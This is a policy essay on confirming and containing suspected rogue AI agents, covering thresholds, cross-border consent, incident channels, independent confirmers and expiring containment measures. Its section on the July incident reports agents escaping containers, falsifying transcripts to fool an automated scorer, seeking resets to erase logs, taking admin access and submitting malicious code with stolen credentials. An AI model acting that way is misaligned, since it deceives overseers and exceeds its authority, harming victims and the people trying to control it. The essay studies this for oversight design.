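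Consent also changes the expected costs of acting. Suppose that suspending the forty machines would do $2 million of harm if the suspicion were wrong (C) and save $20 million if it were right (B), which gives a threshold of 9%. Suppose also that, without consent, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the host mistakes the shutdown for an attack and a $100 billion crisis follows, which adds an expected cost of $10 million. The host could make this mistake whether or not the suspicion was right, so C rises to $12 million, B falls to $10 million, and the threshold rises to 55%. Advance consent could remove most of that increase.

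States have agreed on emergency rules of this kind before. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, and two years later governments adopted a convention on such interventions. Schaller proposes this convention as a starting point for cyber emergencies. The convention requires a coastal state to consult other states, notify those affected and keep its measures proportionate, and it includes rules on compensation. The state may skip consultation in cases of extreme urgency, and it doesn't have to show that its measure is the only one that would work.

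The comparison is limited because the convention covers ships on the high seas, while data centres stand on a state's own territory. Few governments would let foreigners disable machines there, even for 12 hours. A more realistic agreement would commit the host to suspending the machines itself within an hour of receiving the agreed records. Close allies might also allow the victim to act if the host missed that deadline.

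### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are much further from such an agreement. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and China confirmed this the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. A communication channel also does not give either state permission to act on the other's territory.

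The channel may not have been working by November. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, paraphrased US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the countries "are establishing" a direct way to warn each other promptly of serious incidents (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

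Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both countries honor it, the agreement would not help an official identify an agent that no military had deployed.

The channel's usefulness will depend largely on which incidents the countries report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is better for early containment, because a warning takes little effort and would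 reach the other country before such harm occurred. It might produce too many warnings, though, unless the countries limited it to agents that their operators could not immediately stop.

Governments can only share incidents they know about. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. If the July agents had entered a Chinese company, OpenAI would not have known until it matched the evidence. A channel for sending the victim's evidence to developers could therefore have helped sooner than one that relied on OpenAI to report the intrusion.

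### Sharing evidence without giving away secrets

Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The most useful evidence is not always the most secret. The match of 20 July relied on stolen credentials and the name of a server, not on model weights or details of OpenAI's training. A state could share evidence like this, along with the times of the attacks and the addresses involved, after replacing the credentials. It should usually withhold details of the flaw that let the agent in until the victims have repaired it.

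States can compare some files without exchanging them. Each computes a *hash*, a short code derived from a file's contents, and if the codes match, the files are almost certainly identical. Hashes don't hide internet addresses as well, because the older addressing system has only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can quickly hash every one to find which address a code represents. There may also be no matching files to find if an agent rewrites its tools for each victim.

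Another test requires no logs. The victim asks the host to pause the forty machines for a minute at two randomly chosen times and checks whether the attack stops. Suppose the attack is quiet 5% of the time anyway. If the pauses are far enough apart to be independent, the chance that it would be quiet both times by coincidence is one in 400. If the attack stopped during both pauses, that would be strong evidence that it depends on those machines and that the host can stop it. It would not establish who was in control, and an agent with copies elsewhere might switch to other machines.

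### When the other state denies it

A denial is usually weak evidence. If a guilty state would deny an attack 95% of the time and an innocent state would always deny it, a denial lowers a 50% probability of guilt only to about 49%. An admission that an AI has escaped needs checking too. A state that ordered an attack might prefer to call it an accident, particularly if other governments were known to forgive accidents.

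The victim should find out exactly what the other state is denying. If that state says the attack is not coming from its territory, the victim can send times and addresses for it to check against its traffic records. If it says the machines are not its own, it should have less reason to object to suspending them. If it says the machines are under control, it can show this by pausing them. Refusing all these requests would be more suspicious than a simple denial, though an innocent state might refuse because the machines also do secret work or it suspects a trick.

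A refusal can also strengthen the victim's legal position without adding any evidence about the AI. The host now knows about the attack, so the victim has a stronger argument that the host is failing in its duty to stop it. The victim can also show more easily that it has no other way to protect the hospitals. The victim should therefore record what it sent and when, and continue blocking the traffic at home while it waits.

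If the victim still decides to disable the machines, it should use the narrowest measure that would work and tell the host what it is doing as it begins, so that the host is less likely to mistake the shutdown for the start of a wider attack. It should send that message over a line that does not depend on the affected networks. Participants in one of the RAND exercises warned that a rogue AI as widespread as the one in their scenario would probably have compromised ordinary communications already.

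## Who confirms the suspicion, and how fast

A government that disables forty foreign machines, or a provider that suspends a customer, still has to find out whether the suspicion was right. The developer can often tell fastest but has the most to lose from the answer, and whoever ordered the measure wants it to have been justified. An *independent confirmer* is a person or body, other than the developer or whoever ordered the measure, that checks the suspicion. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the July attack is the most complete test so far of what outsiders can check and how long they need.

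### Six days at OpenAI

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left one another.

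The investigators established that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told them to solve ExploitGym tasks using one specified flaw each, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. The investigators could therefore largely rule out that an authorised person had told the agents to attack.

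The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. This scope excluded the agents' use of message boards during training in May and their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they could not test whether it would attack again or do something worse.

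OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. I think readers should mostly believe them, though this worry means they were not fully independent.

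### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained actions the agents had faked. An agent would break out of its container (the sealed-off software environment it ran in) and replace part of the system that carried out its commands. The transcript then showed one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST".

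All the fakes that the investigators found were small experiments, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed more sophisticated fakes. Agents could also have altered the message board's records, because they had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July.

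A confirmer should therefore check a transcript against a record that someone else made. If the transcript shows an agent installing a harmless program at a moment when the victim's log shows an attack from the same machine, one of the two is wrong. This comparison needs exact times, but the transcripts had none for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct them, and they checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

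Most transcripts were also extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for a figure. They could also be too forgiving. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR found no sign that Sol lied but could not rule it out.

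### Why a quick answer should leave out the motive

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, deep investigations of the worst. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so investigators need to know what in training causes them and whether the planned remedies would work. To find out, they would have to run the models, interview staff, search the training data and perhaps retrain a model with some of that data removed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower inquiries first to establish basic facts.

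The basic facts can come much faster because some of them only require a search. OpenAI compiled its first set of transcripts for the investigators by searching for terms such as Hugging Face's domain name, and its final set by searching for part of the message board's address. A developer that received a victim's domain, server names and stolen credentials could run the same kind of search within hours. The search would show whether the developer's agents had been on the victim's systems, which is what a responder most needs to know, but it would not explain why.

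Early explanations also tend to change. In July, The Decoder reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. When the investigators classified the agents' reasoning, they found that about 60% were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. The difference matters to OpenAI when it decides how to train the next model, but it would not have mattered to Hugging Face on 13 July.

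The most common criticism of the investigation is that it happened on OpenAI's terms. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who point out that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about the restrictions on the investigators in a letter of 9 September, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Needing consent is an even bigger obstacle to a quick check than to a slow one, because a confirmer with a 24-hour deadline doesn't have time to negotiate access first. Even though OpenAI was willing, it and the investigators didn't reach their agreement until 29 July, nine days after the match.

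### The candidates compared

| Candidate | What it can see | Skill | Independence | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Instructions, reasoning and actions of agents on its own servers | Best on its own models | None | Hours, if someone sends it the evidence |
| Cloud provider | Accounts, machines and traffic | Strong on intrusions, weaker on why an agent acts | Limited: it may have ordered the measure, and the customer pays it | Minutes to hours |
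| Hired security firm | Whatever its client shows it | Strong on intrusions | Its client pays it | Hours to a day |
| National cyber agency | Reports from many victims, and some records it can demand | Strong on intrusions and hostile states | Good, unless its own government ordered the measure | Hours |
| AI security institute | Models that developers let it test | Strong on models | Same limit as the cyber agency, and it needs developers' goodwill | Probably days |
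| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to | Strong on agents' behaviour | Depends on who grants access and who pays | Days to weeks, or hours if already on site |
| Accident-investigation body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Somebody would have to build it | Best | Weeks to months |

Every candidate has a weakness. The developer can answer quickly, but its lawyers may object to answering for fear of a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

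Arnold and Llerena argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in experts like METR. The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Its investigators set out within hours, but it usually needs about a month for a preliminary report and a year or more for a full one. An AI version would be well suited to explaining an incident but too slow to confirm it on the first night. The Board's rule that nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages would still help with both tasks, because it makes cooperation safer for manufacturers.

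A bill before Congress by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would instead license private verifiers for the most powerful models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The continuous monitoring could help with a quick check if the verifiers also had to be reachable at night.

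A national cyber agency seems the best choice to lead for the first day. It works round the clock, victims and carriers already report to it, and it does not depend on any developer for money. It mostly lacks people who can read an agent's transcript, but an AI institute or an outside evaluator could keep some on call. If the agency's own government ordered the measure, another body should lead, perhaps the agency of an allied country.

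### What the embedded evaluators may look at

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These evaluators might seem well placed to confirm a suspicion, since they would already be there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

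Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

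But METR's staff cannot see customer data. They could have helped check an incident like the one in July, when the developer was running the agents itself. In the night-shift engineer's case, the agent belongs to a customer, so METR's staff may not read the record of its instructions. That limit protects privacy and is reasonable in ordinary times. An emergency exception for a single account, with a written record of who looked at what, would do little harm to other customers.

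OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Each agreement covers a project with a fixed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

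Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo includes.

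Many of the disputes so far have been about publication, which matters for public trust but hardly at all on the first night, when a confirmer only has to tell the responders privately whether the suspicion holds up. Being able to speak to staff matters much more then. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees over their handling of sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an engineer who has heard the story may hesitate before telling an outsider what an agent is doing.

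The agreements as described cover planned assessments lasting weeks or months, not responses to alarms. Adding an on-call duty would take fairly little extra work, because the hard part, giving qualified outsiders access, has already begun.

### Checking a missile warning in minutes

Nuclear warning officers have had to confirm much worse suspicions in far less time. The United States compares readings from two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars track the missile in flight. Because the sensors work on different principles, a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both at once.

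On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who saw no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes, although fighter jets had already taken off. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip made screens show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed no missiles.

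During the false missile warning of 1979, the command posts agreed because they all got their data from the same computers, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the warning was real. The officers got a useful answer by checking the sensors directly. An official who hears from three agencies that an AI has escaped should likewise ask which log each agency read, since all three may have relied on the same one.

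On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Ground radar, the second kind of sensor, was too slow to check the report because it could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm without waiting, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. His good judgement saved the situation, but a procedure shouldn't depend on who is on shift. For a suspected rogue AI, the second source should be one that can provide evidence before the decision is due, such as a carrier's traffic records, even if a developer's transcript would eventually provide more.

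Missile warning is also easier in one respect, because one government owns all the sensors and has tested them for decades. The records that would confirm a rogue AI belong to competing companies, which don't have to share them with each other.

### Asking a government for an answer within a day

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, provide for countries that may be reluctant to share information about an outbreak. When the World Health Organization (WHO) picks up a rumour of an outbreak, perhaps from the press or from doctors, it asks the country concerned to verify it. The country must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours, along with whatever information it has. If the country refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough.

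Countries must also report events themselves. They must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. For any other event, officials answer four questions: whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the country then has 24 hours to notify WHO.

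A similar rule for AI could use four questions: is the activity doing serious harm, is it unusual, has it spread beyond its owner's systems, and has the owner failed to stop it? On 13 July, Hugging Face could have answered yes to at least the second and third. Two yes answers would be much too weak a reason to shut down a model, but the health rule only triggers a message. Answering a verification request takes a developer perhaps an hour of searching, so the request can be sent on weak evidence.

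The deadline helps only if the party being asked is willing to meet it. WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. The regulations have no penalty for a late reply. A contract or licence could impose one on an AI developer, which is easier to punish than a state.

### What to ask after 1, 6, 24 and 72 hours

The proposed timetable below runs from the start of the containment measure. It begins with the evidence the victim already has and leaves claims that are harder to confirm until someone has had time to find the relevant records.

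| By | Question | Minimum record | Who hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Is the harmful activity real, and is this system the source? | The victim's log with times and addresses, and a matching record that someone else made | Victim; cloud provider or carrier |
| 6 hours | Does anyone recognise the system, and can they stop it? | Results of developers' searches for the victim's domain, server names and stolen credentials; the customer's answer; the effect of a pause | Developers; customer; cloud provider |
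| 24 hours | Is it an AI agent, and did anyone tell it to do this? | The agent's instructions and its transcript around the first hostile step, with exact times | Whoever runs the agent, or the developer that serves the model |
| 72 hours | Have all copies stopped, and could similar agents do the same? | A list of running copies, of the keys they used and of large outgoing transfers | Developer; cloud providers |

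The last two deadlines already have a precedent in the NIS2 Directive, a European law on network security. It requires cloud providers, among others, to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The six-hour deadline is more ambitious. OpenAI needed at least twice that long to match its own alert to the attack in July, although nobody had sent it anything to search for.

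Confirmers will miss even generous deadlines if they wait until after an alarm to arrange their tools. At OpenAI, safety filters at first interfered with the investigators' analysis, as they had at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to supply an unfiltered version of the model. It also raised the amount of text the investigators could process per minute tenfold over the three visits. Each large developer could agree in advance on an unfiltered model, an allowance of computing power and a phone line staffed seven days a week.

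The confirmer should request little data, because confirmers are targets too. METR (2026) found this when an intruder got into a system that a faulty, largely AI-written application had exposed to the internet. The intruder spent three weeks using a stolen key to METR's account with publicly available models. A confirmer that stored model weights or thousands of customers' transcripts would attract more determined thieves. For the first day, it needs only a few log extracts, and it can read the transcript on the developer's premises.

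The confirmer must also be free to answer "not yet", because someone who has to say yes or no at hour 24 will be tempted to guess. If an open-weight model is running on stolen machines, there may be nobody to hand over the agent's instructions. The confirmer can then report only that it asked every likely owner and none claimed the agent. That is evidence of loss of control but not proof, because a criminal wouldn't claim the agent either. Whether the measure should then lapse depends on the rule that authorised it.

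### Stopping the system without destroying the evidence

A careless shutdown can destroy the records that the timetable requires. Switching a machine off erases its memory, which may hold the agent's latest instructions and the keys to its encrypted files. A cloud provider can usually avoid this loss by pausing the machine and copying its memory and disk first. A victim that rebuilds its servers, as Hugging Face did, should copy the old disks before wiping them.

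Some agents' environments also lose evidence. At OpenAI, a container reset erased the recent part of an agent's transcript, and some agents tried to trigger a reset for that reason, apparently without success. A log is safest when the system records each action with its exact time and immediately sends the record to a separate machine, where the agent cannot reach it.

The weights matter because a transcript shows only what the model did once. With the weights, investigators can put the model back in the same situation many times and see how often it attacks, or change one instruction to see whether it caused the attack. They can also check whether a file found on another machine is a copy. OpenAI preserved the weights of its research model in encrypted form, which was sensible, but neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could then run it. An encrypted copy that can be decrypted only when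 the developer and an independent body each supply a key would keep the model contained and still let someone study it.

Preserving evidence must not delay containment for long. If a machine is attacking a hospital, the provider should cut its network connection before copying its memory. The agent may notice and begin deleting files, but the provider should accept that risk to protect the hospital.

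### When two confirmers count as one

Suppose two reviewers each misread a log 5% of the time, independently of each other. They will both be wrong in about one case in 400. But if they both read the same log, and an agent has falsified 4% of such logs well enough to fool anyone, they will both be wrong in at least one case in 25. Adding a record from the victim or a carrier would help more than adding a third reviewer, who would barely lower that rate.

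Shared tools cause the same problem less visibly. Two teams that both use GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts may get the same overly kind summary. The American agencies' advice to cross-check with a model from a different family is therefore worth following, and a person should read the key passages. Nobody can read a thousand transcripts in a day, but the answer at hour 24 may depend on a few pages of one.

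Financial ties between evaluators and laboratories are the hardest to remove. METR took no payment for its investigation of OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Accenture has closer ties to Anthropic, the company it evaluates. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

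Access can bias an investigator even if the company doesn't pay it. METR has access inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI, investigated OpenAI's incident and is investigating Anthropic's. It is therefore unusually well informed, and its staff would probably know whom to call. But if it made a finding against either company, it could lose the access that much of its work depends on. There are too few qualified people to exclude everyone with such ties, at least for now.

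Paying confirmers from a common fund, financed by a levy on all large developers, would keep their pay from depending on the answer they give. A rota could assign confirmers to cases so that the suspected developer doesn't choose. The developer should also be unable to end a confirmer's access while a case is open. For a quick check, confirmers with some ties to the developer are tolerable if they disclose those ties with their answer and rely on at least one record that the developer did not produce. The later investigation is less urgent, so using anyone who needs the developer's permission to come back is harder to justify.

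## Measures that expire unless confirmed within hours

A *provisional measure* is a containment measure that ends at a fixed time unless someone confirms it. Whoever writes the rule for such a measure decides in advance what evidence is needed to impose it, how long it may last, who can confirm it and what happens if that person doesn't respond.

A short rule could let a provider's night-shift engineer suspend everything a customer rents if the provider's records and a victim's log both show an attack coming from the customer's machines. The suspension would end after 12 hours unless the national cyber agency had checked both records and upheld it. The engineer could then act without waiting for permission, and a delay in checking wouldn't keep the customer offline for a week.

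### Existing rules that work this way

Governments and stock exchanges already have rules that let someone act first and justify it later, or that end a measure automatically.

| Rule | Trigger | Who acts first | Deadline | Confirmer | If nobody confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency wiretap | Danger of death or serious injury, or certain conspiracies, with grounds for an ordinary order | A specially designated officer | 48 hours to apply | A judge | Ends when the judge refuses or the officer gets the communication |
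| US emergency foreign-intelligence surveillance | An emergency, with a factual basis for an ordinary order | The attorney general | 7 days | A judge | Surveillance ends |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | A serious emergency that existing law may not be enough to handle | Ministers | 7 days after they put the regulations to Parliament | Both Houses | The regulations lapse |
| US stock-market halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day | The exchanges, automatically | 15 minutes | Nobody | Trading resumes |
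| Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's sanitary agreement | A possible danger to health, with insufficient scientific evidence | The importing country | A "reasonable period" | The same country, or a trade panel if another country complains | The measure continues |

The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* gives an officer who starts a wiretap without a court order 48 hours to apply for one, but it sets no deadline for the judge, so the tap can keep running while the judge considers the application. The law is stricter about *pen registers*, even though these devices record only which numbers a phone calls and not what anyone says. Under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 3125*, officers must stop using one after 48 hours unless a judge has issued an order. A containment rule should copy the pen register's deadline, because otherwise containment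 could continue indefinitely if the confirmer never answered.

For foreign-intelligence surveillance, the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* requires the attorney general to inform a judge when approving the surveillance. If no judge approves it, the government can use almost nothing it learned, which gives officials a reason not to start with a weak case. A containment rule needs some other deterrent, such as a fixed payment for each false alarm, because a mistaken shutdown does its damage before anyone rejects it. The original surveillance law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978), allowed only 24 hours for the application, and Congress has since extended this to seven days. Anyone who sets a 12-hour limit for AI should expect similar pressure to lengthen it.

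Emergency regulations in Britain lapse seven days after a minister lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, according to the UK Parliament's *Part 2 Emergency powers*. The UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) also provides for recalling Parliament if it would otherwise be away for more than five days, so that it can vote. However, the seven days start only when the minister lays the regulations, and the minister only has to do that as soon as is reasonably practicable. The time limit on an AI containment measure should instead start when the machines are shut down.

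Nobody has to confirm a stock-market halt because its purpose is to give traders time to think, but time isn't always enough. China introduced a 15-minute halt in January 2016, and the second time it took effect, prices fell so fast after trading resumed that the market closed for the day within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. If responders don't learn or repair anything during a provisional measure, they are likely to face the same attack when it ends.

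Article 5.7 sets no fixed expiry, but it requires a country to look for the evidence it lacks and then review the measure. In 1999 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that Japan had not reviewed a fruit-testing rule within a reasonable period, more than three years after the duty took effect. An AI incident needs a far faster review, but the duty to seek evidence is worth copying. A containment measure could end early if the responder hasn't asked the customer and the likely developers for their records within the first hour.

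### How often confirmers refuse

Judges rarely refuse surveillance requests. They denied one wiretap application in 2014 (infoDOCKET, *Surveillance Data 2014 Wiretap Report Released by US Courts*, 2015) and none in 2015 (The Intercept, *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption*, 2016). The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports on the foreign-intelligence surveillance court, and the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004 Annual Report 2024–25* covers devices such as hidden microphones and trackers.

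| Requests | Period | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretaps | 2014 | 3,554 | 1 |
| US wiretaps | 2015 | 4,148 | 0 |
| US foreign-intelligence surveillance and searches | 2025 | 157 as proposed, 82 with changes | 3 in full, 15 in part |
| Australian surveillance devices | 2023–24 | 636 | 12 |
| Australian surveillance devices | 2024–25 | 743 | 0 |

The Intercept takes the American wiretap figures as a sign of extreme deference. IPCO, which oversees surveillance in Britain, also reports few refusals, but its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* credits the care public authorities take over their applications. A low refusal rate is consistent with both explanations.

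The foreign-intelligence court's approval rate depends on which applications are counted. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, but it had changed or refused 100 of the 257 proposed applications (39%) that the government submitted first. After that first review, the government can revise or withdraw a weak request, so the final count doesn't record it as a refusal.

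Australia's data disruption warrants, which let police alter or delete data on a computer to frustrate a crime, are closer to containment. Officials issued four in 2024–25, including one they had refused until the applicant supplied more information. An official asked to confirm a containment measure could likewise refuse until given more information, as long as it arrives before the measure expires.

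None of these figures separates emergencies from ordinary requests, so they don't show how often a confirmer reverses an action already taken. Emergency powers may also produce few cases to study. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) counted only 80 urgent approvals among 3,059 British interception warrants, and the Queensland Parliament's *Surveillance Device Warrants* records no emergency authorisations in that state in 2024–25.

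### What an expiry time does to the threshold

Expiry lowers the evidentiary threshold, C / (C + B), where C is the cost of a false alarm and B is the harm avoided if the suspicion is right. Suppose that a measure costs $2 million an hour and B is $1 billion. If the measure lasts 18 days, a false alarm costs $864 million and the threshold is about 46%. If it expires after one hour, a false alarm costs $2 million and the threshold is about 0.2%. These figures are invented, except that 18 days is about how long the export restriction of June 2026 lasted.

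| What happens | C | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm ends after 12 hours | $24 million | $1 billion | 2.3% |
| The same, but the confirmer misses a fifth of real cases and release forfeits the whole benefit | $24 million | $800 million | 2.9% |
| A false alarm ends after 12 hours, but the confirmer wrongly upholds one in 20, which then last 18 days | $66 million | $1 billion | 6.2% |
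| Every false alarm lasts 18 days | $864 million | $1 billion | 46% |

A responder with a 10% suspicion could therefore act under a 12-hour rule but not under a rule that usually leads to an 18-day shutdown. The confirmer's mistakes also affect the threshold. In this example, wrongly upholding one false alarm in 20 raises it more than wrongly releasing a fifth of real cases, because a few very long false alarms do more harm than all the short ones together. If B were much larger, C would matter less and missed cases would be the greater worry.

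The lower threshold also means many more false alarms. Someone who always acted at exactly 2.3% would be wrong about 42 times for every real case. By the formula, this breaks even, because 42 false alarms at $24 million each cost about as much as one real case would. But this calculation holds only if the measures actually end after 12 hours.

### How long the clock should run

A longer time limit gives the confirmer more time to identify a real case but makes each false alarm more expensive. Suppose the confirmer would miss 20% of real cases in 12 hours but only 5% in 48 hours. Extending the limit from 12 to 48 hours raises the cost of a false alarm (C) from $24 million to $96 million and the benefit of acting on a real case (B) from $800 million to $950 million. The longer limit is better only if the suspicion has more than about a 32% chance of being right. The time limit should therefore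 be shorter when the evidence is weaker, even though weak evidence takes longer to check.

The deadline for confirmation has to include nights and weekends. The UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) requires a judicial commissioner to review an urgent interception warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued, so a warrant issued on Friday can run unreviewed until Wednesday. OpenAI's three alerts in June and July all fell on weekends. A rule that counted only working days would have given the person confirming the measure the most time when the agents were most active.

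The D.C. Code requires officers to begin an emergency wiretap application within 12 hours and complete it within 72. A containment rule could similarly give the engineer one hour to send the evidence and the confirmer until hour 12 to decide. If the engineer missed the one-hour deadline, the measure would end then, because the confirmer would have no evidence to check.

Twelve hours should be enough to confirm that an attack is real and that the suspended machines are its source. It may well be too short to find out whether anyone controls the AI, since OpenAI needed between 12 and 36 hours just to match its alert to the attack on Hugging Face. The first decision should therefore be about the attack, and the question of who, if anyone, controls the AI can wait until the suspension comes up for renewal.

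### What each renewal should require

A series of short renewals can add up to a shutdown that nobody would have approved at the start. An 18-day shutdown consists of 36 periods of 12 hours. If the confirmer compares the full $1 billion benefit with only the next 12 hours' cost each time, a 3% suspicion is enough to justify every renewal. But the whole shutdown would cost $864 million if the suspicion were wrong, and justifying that cost requires a 46% suspicion. At each renewal, the confirmer should estimate how much longer the measure will probably have to last and compare the benefit with the cost of that whole period.

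To extend a wiretap under American law, officers must meet the original test again and report what the tap has produced so far, or explain why it has produced nothing. Whoever confirms a containment measure should likewise require evidence that was not available last time, such as the agent's instructions or a list of copies still running. If responders have asked for these records and found nothing, the suspicion is usually weaker than it was at the start.

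### Releasing part of a system

The confirmer can choose a partial release instead of a full shutdown or full release. The provider could restore a customer's ordinary services while keeping the suspect machine frozen, or let machines run without access to the wider internet. In the worked example, suppose a partial release restores three quarters of what customers lost and keeps 90% of the protection. An 18-day measure then costs $216 million instead of $864 million, and its threshold falls from 46% to 19%.

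Customers should get a clean copy of their data before anything else is released, because they may be able to use it to start up elsewhere. Railway's users could not retrieve their backups during the outage in May, so they depended on Google and Railway to recover.

### When the confirmer cannot decide

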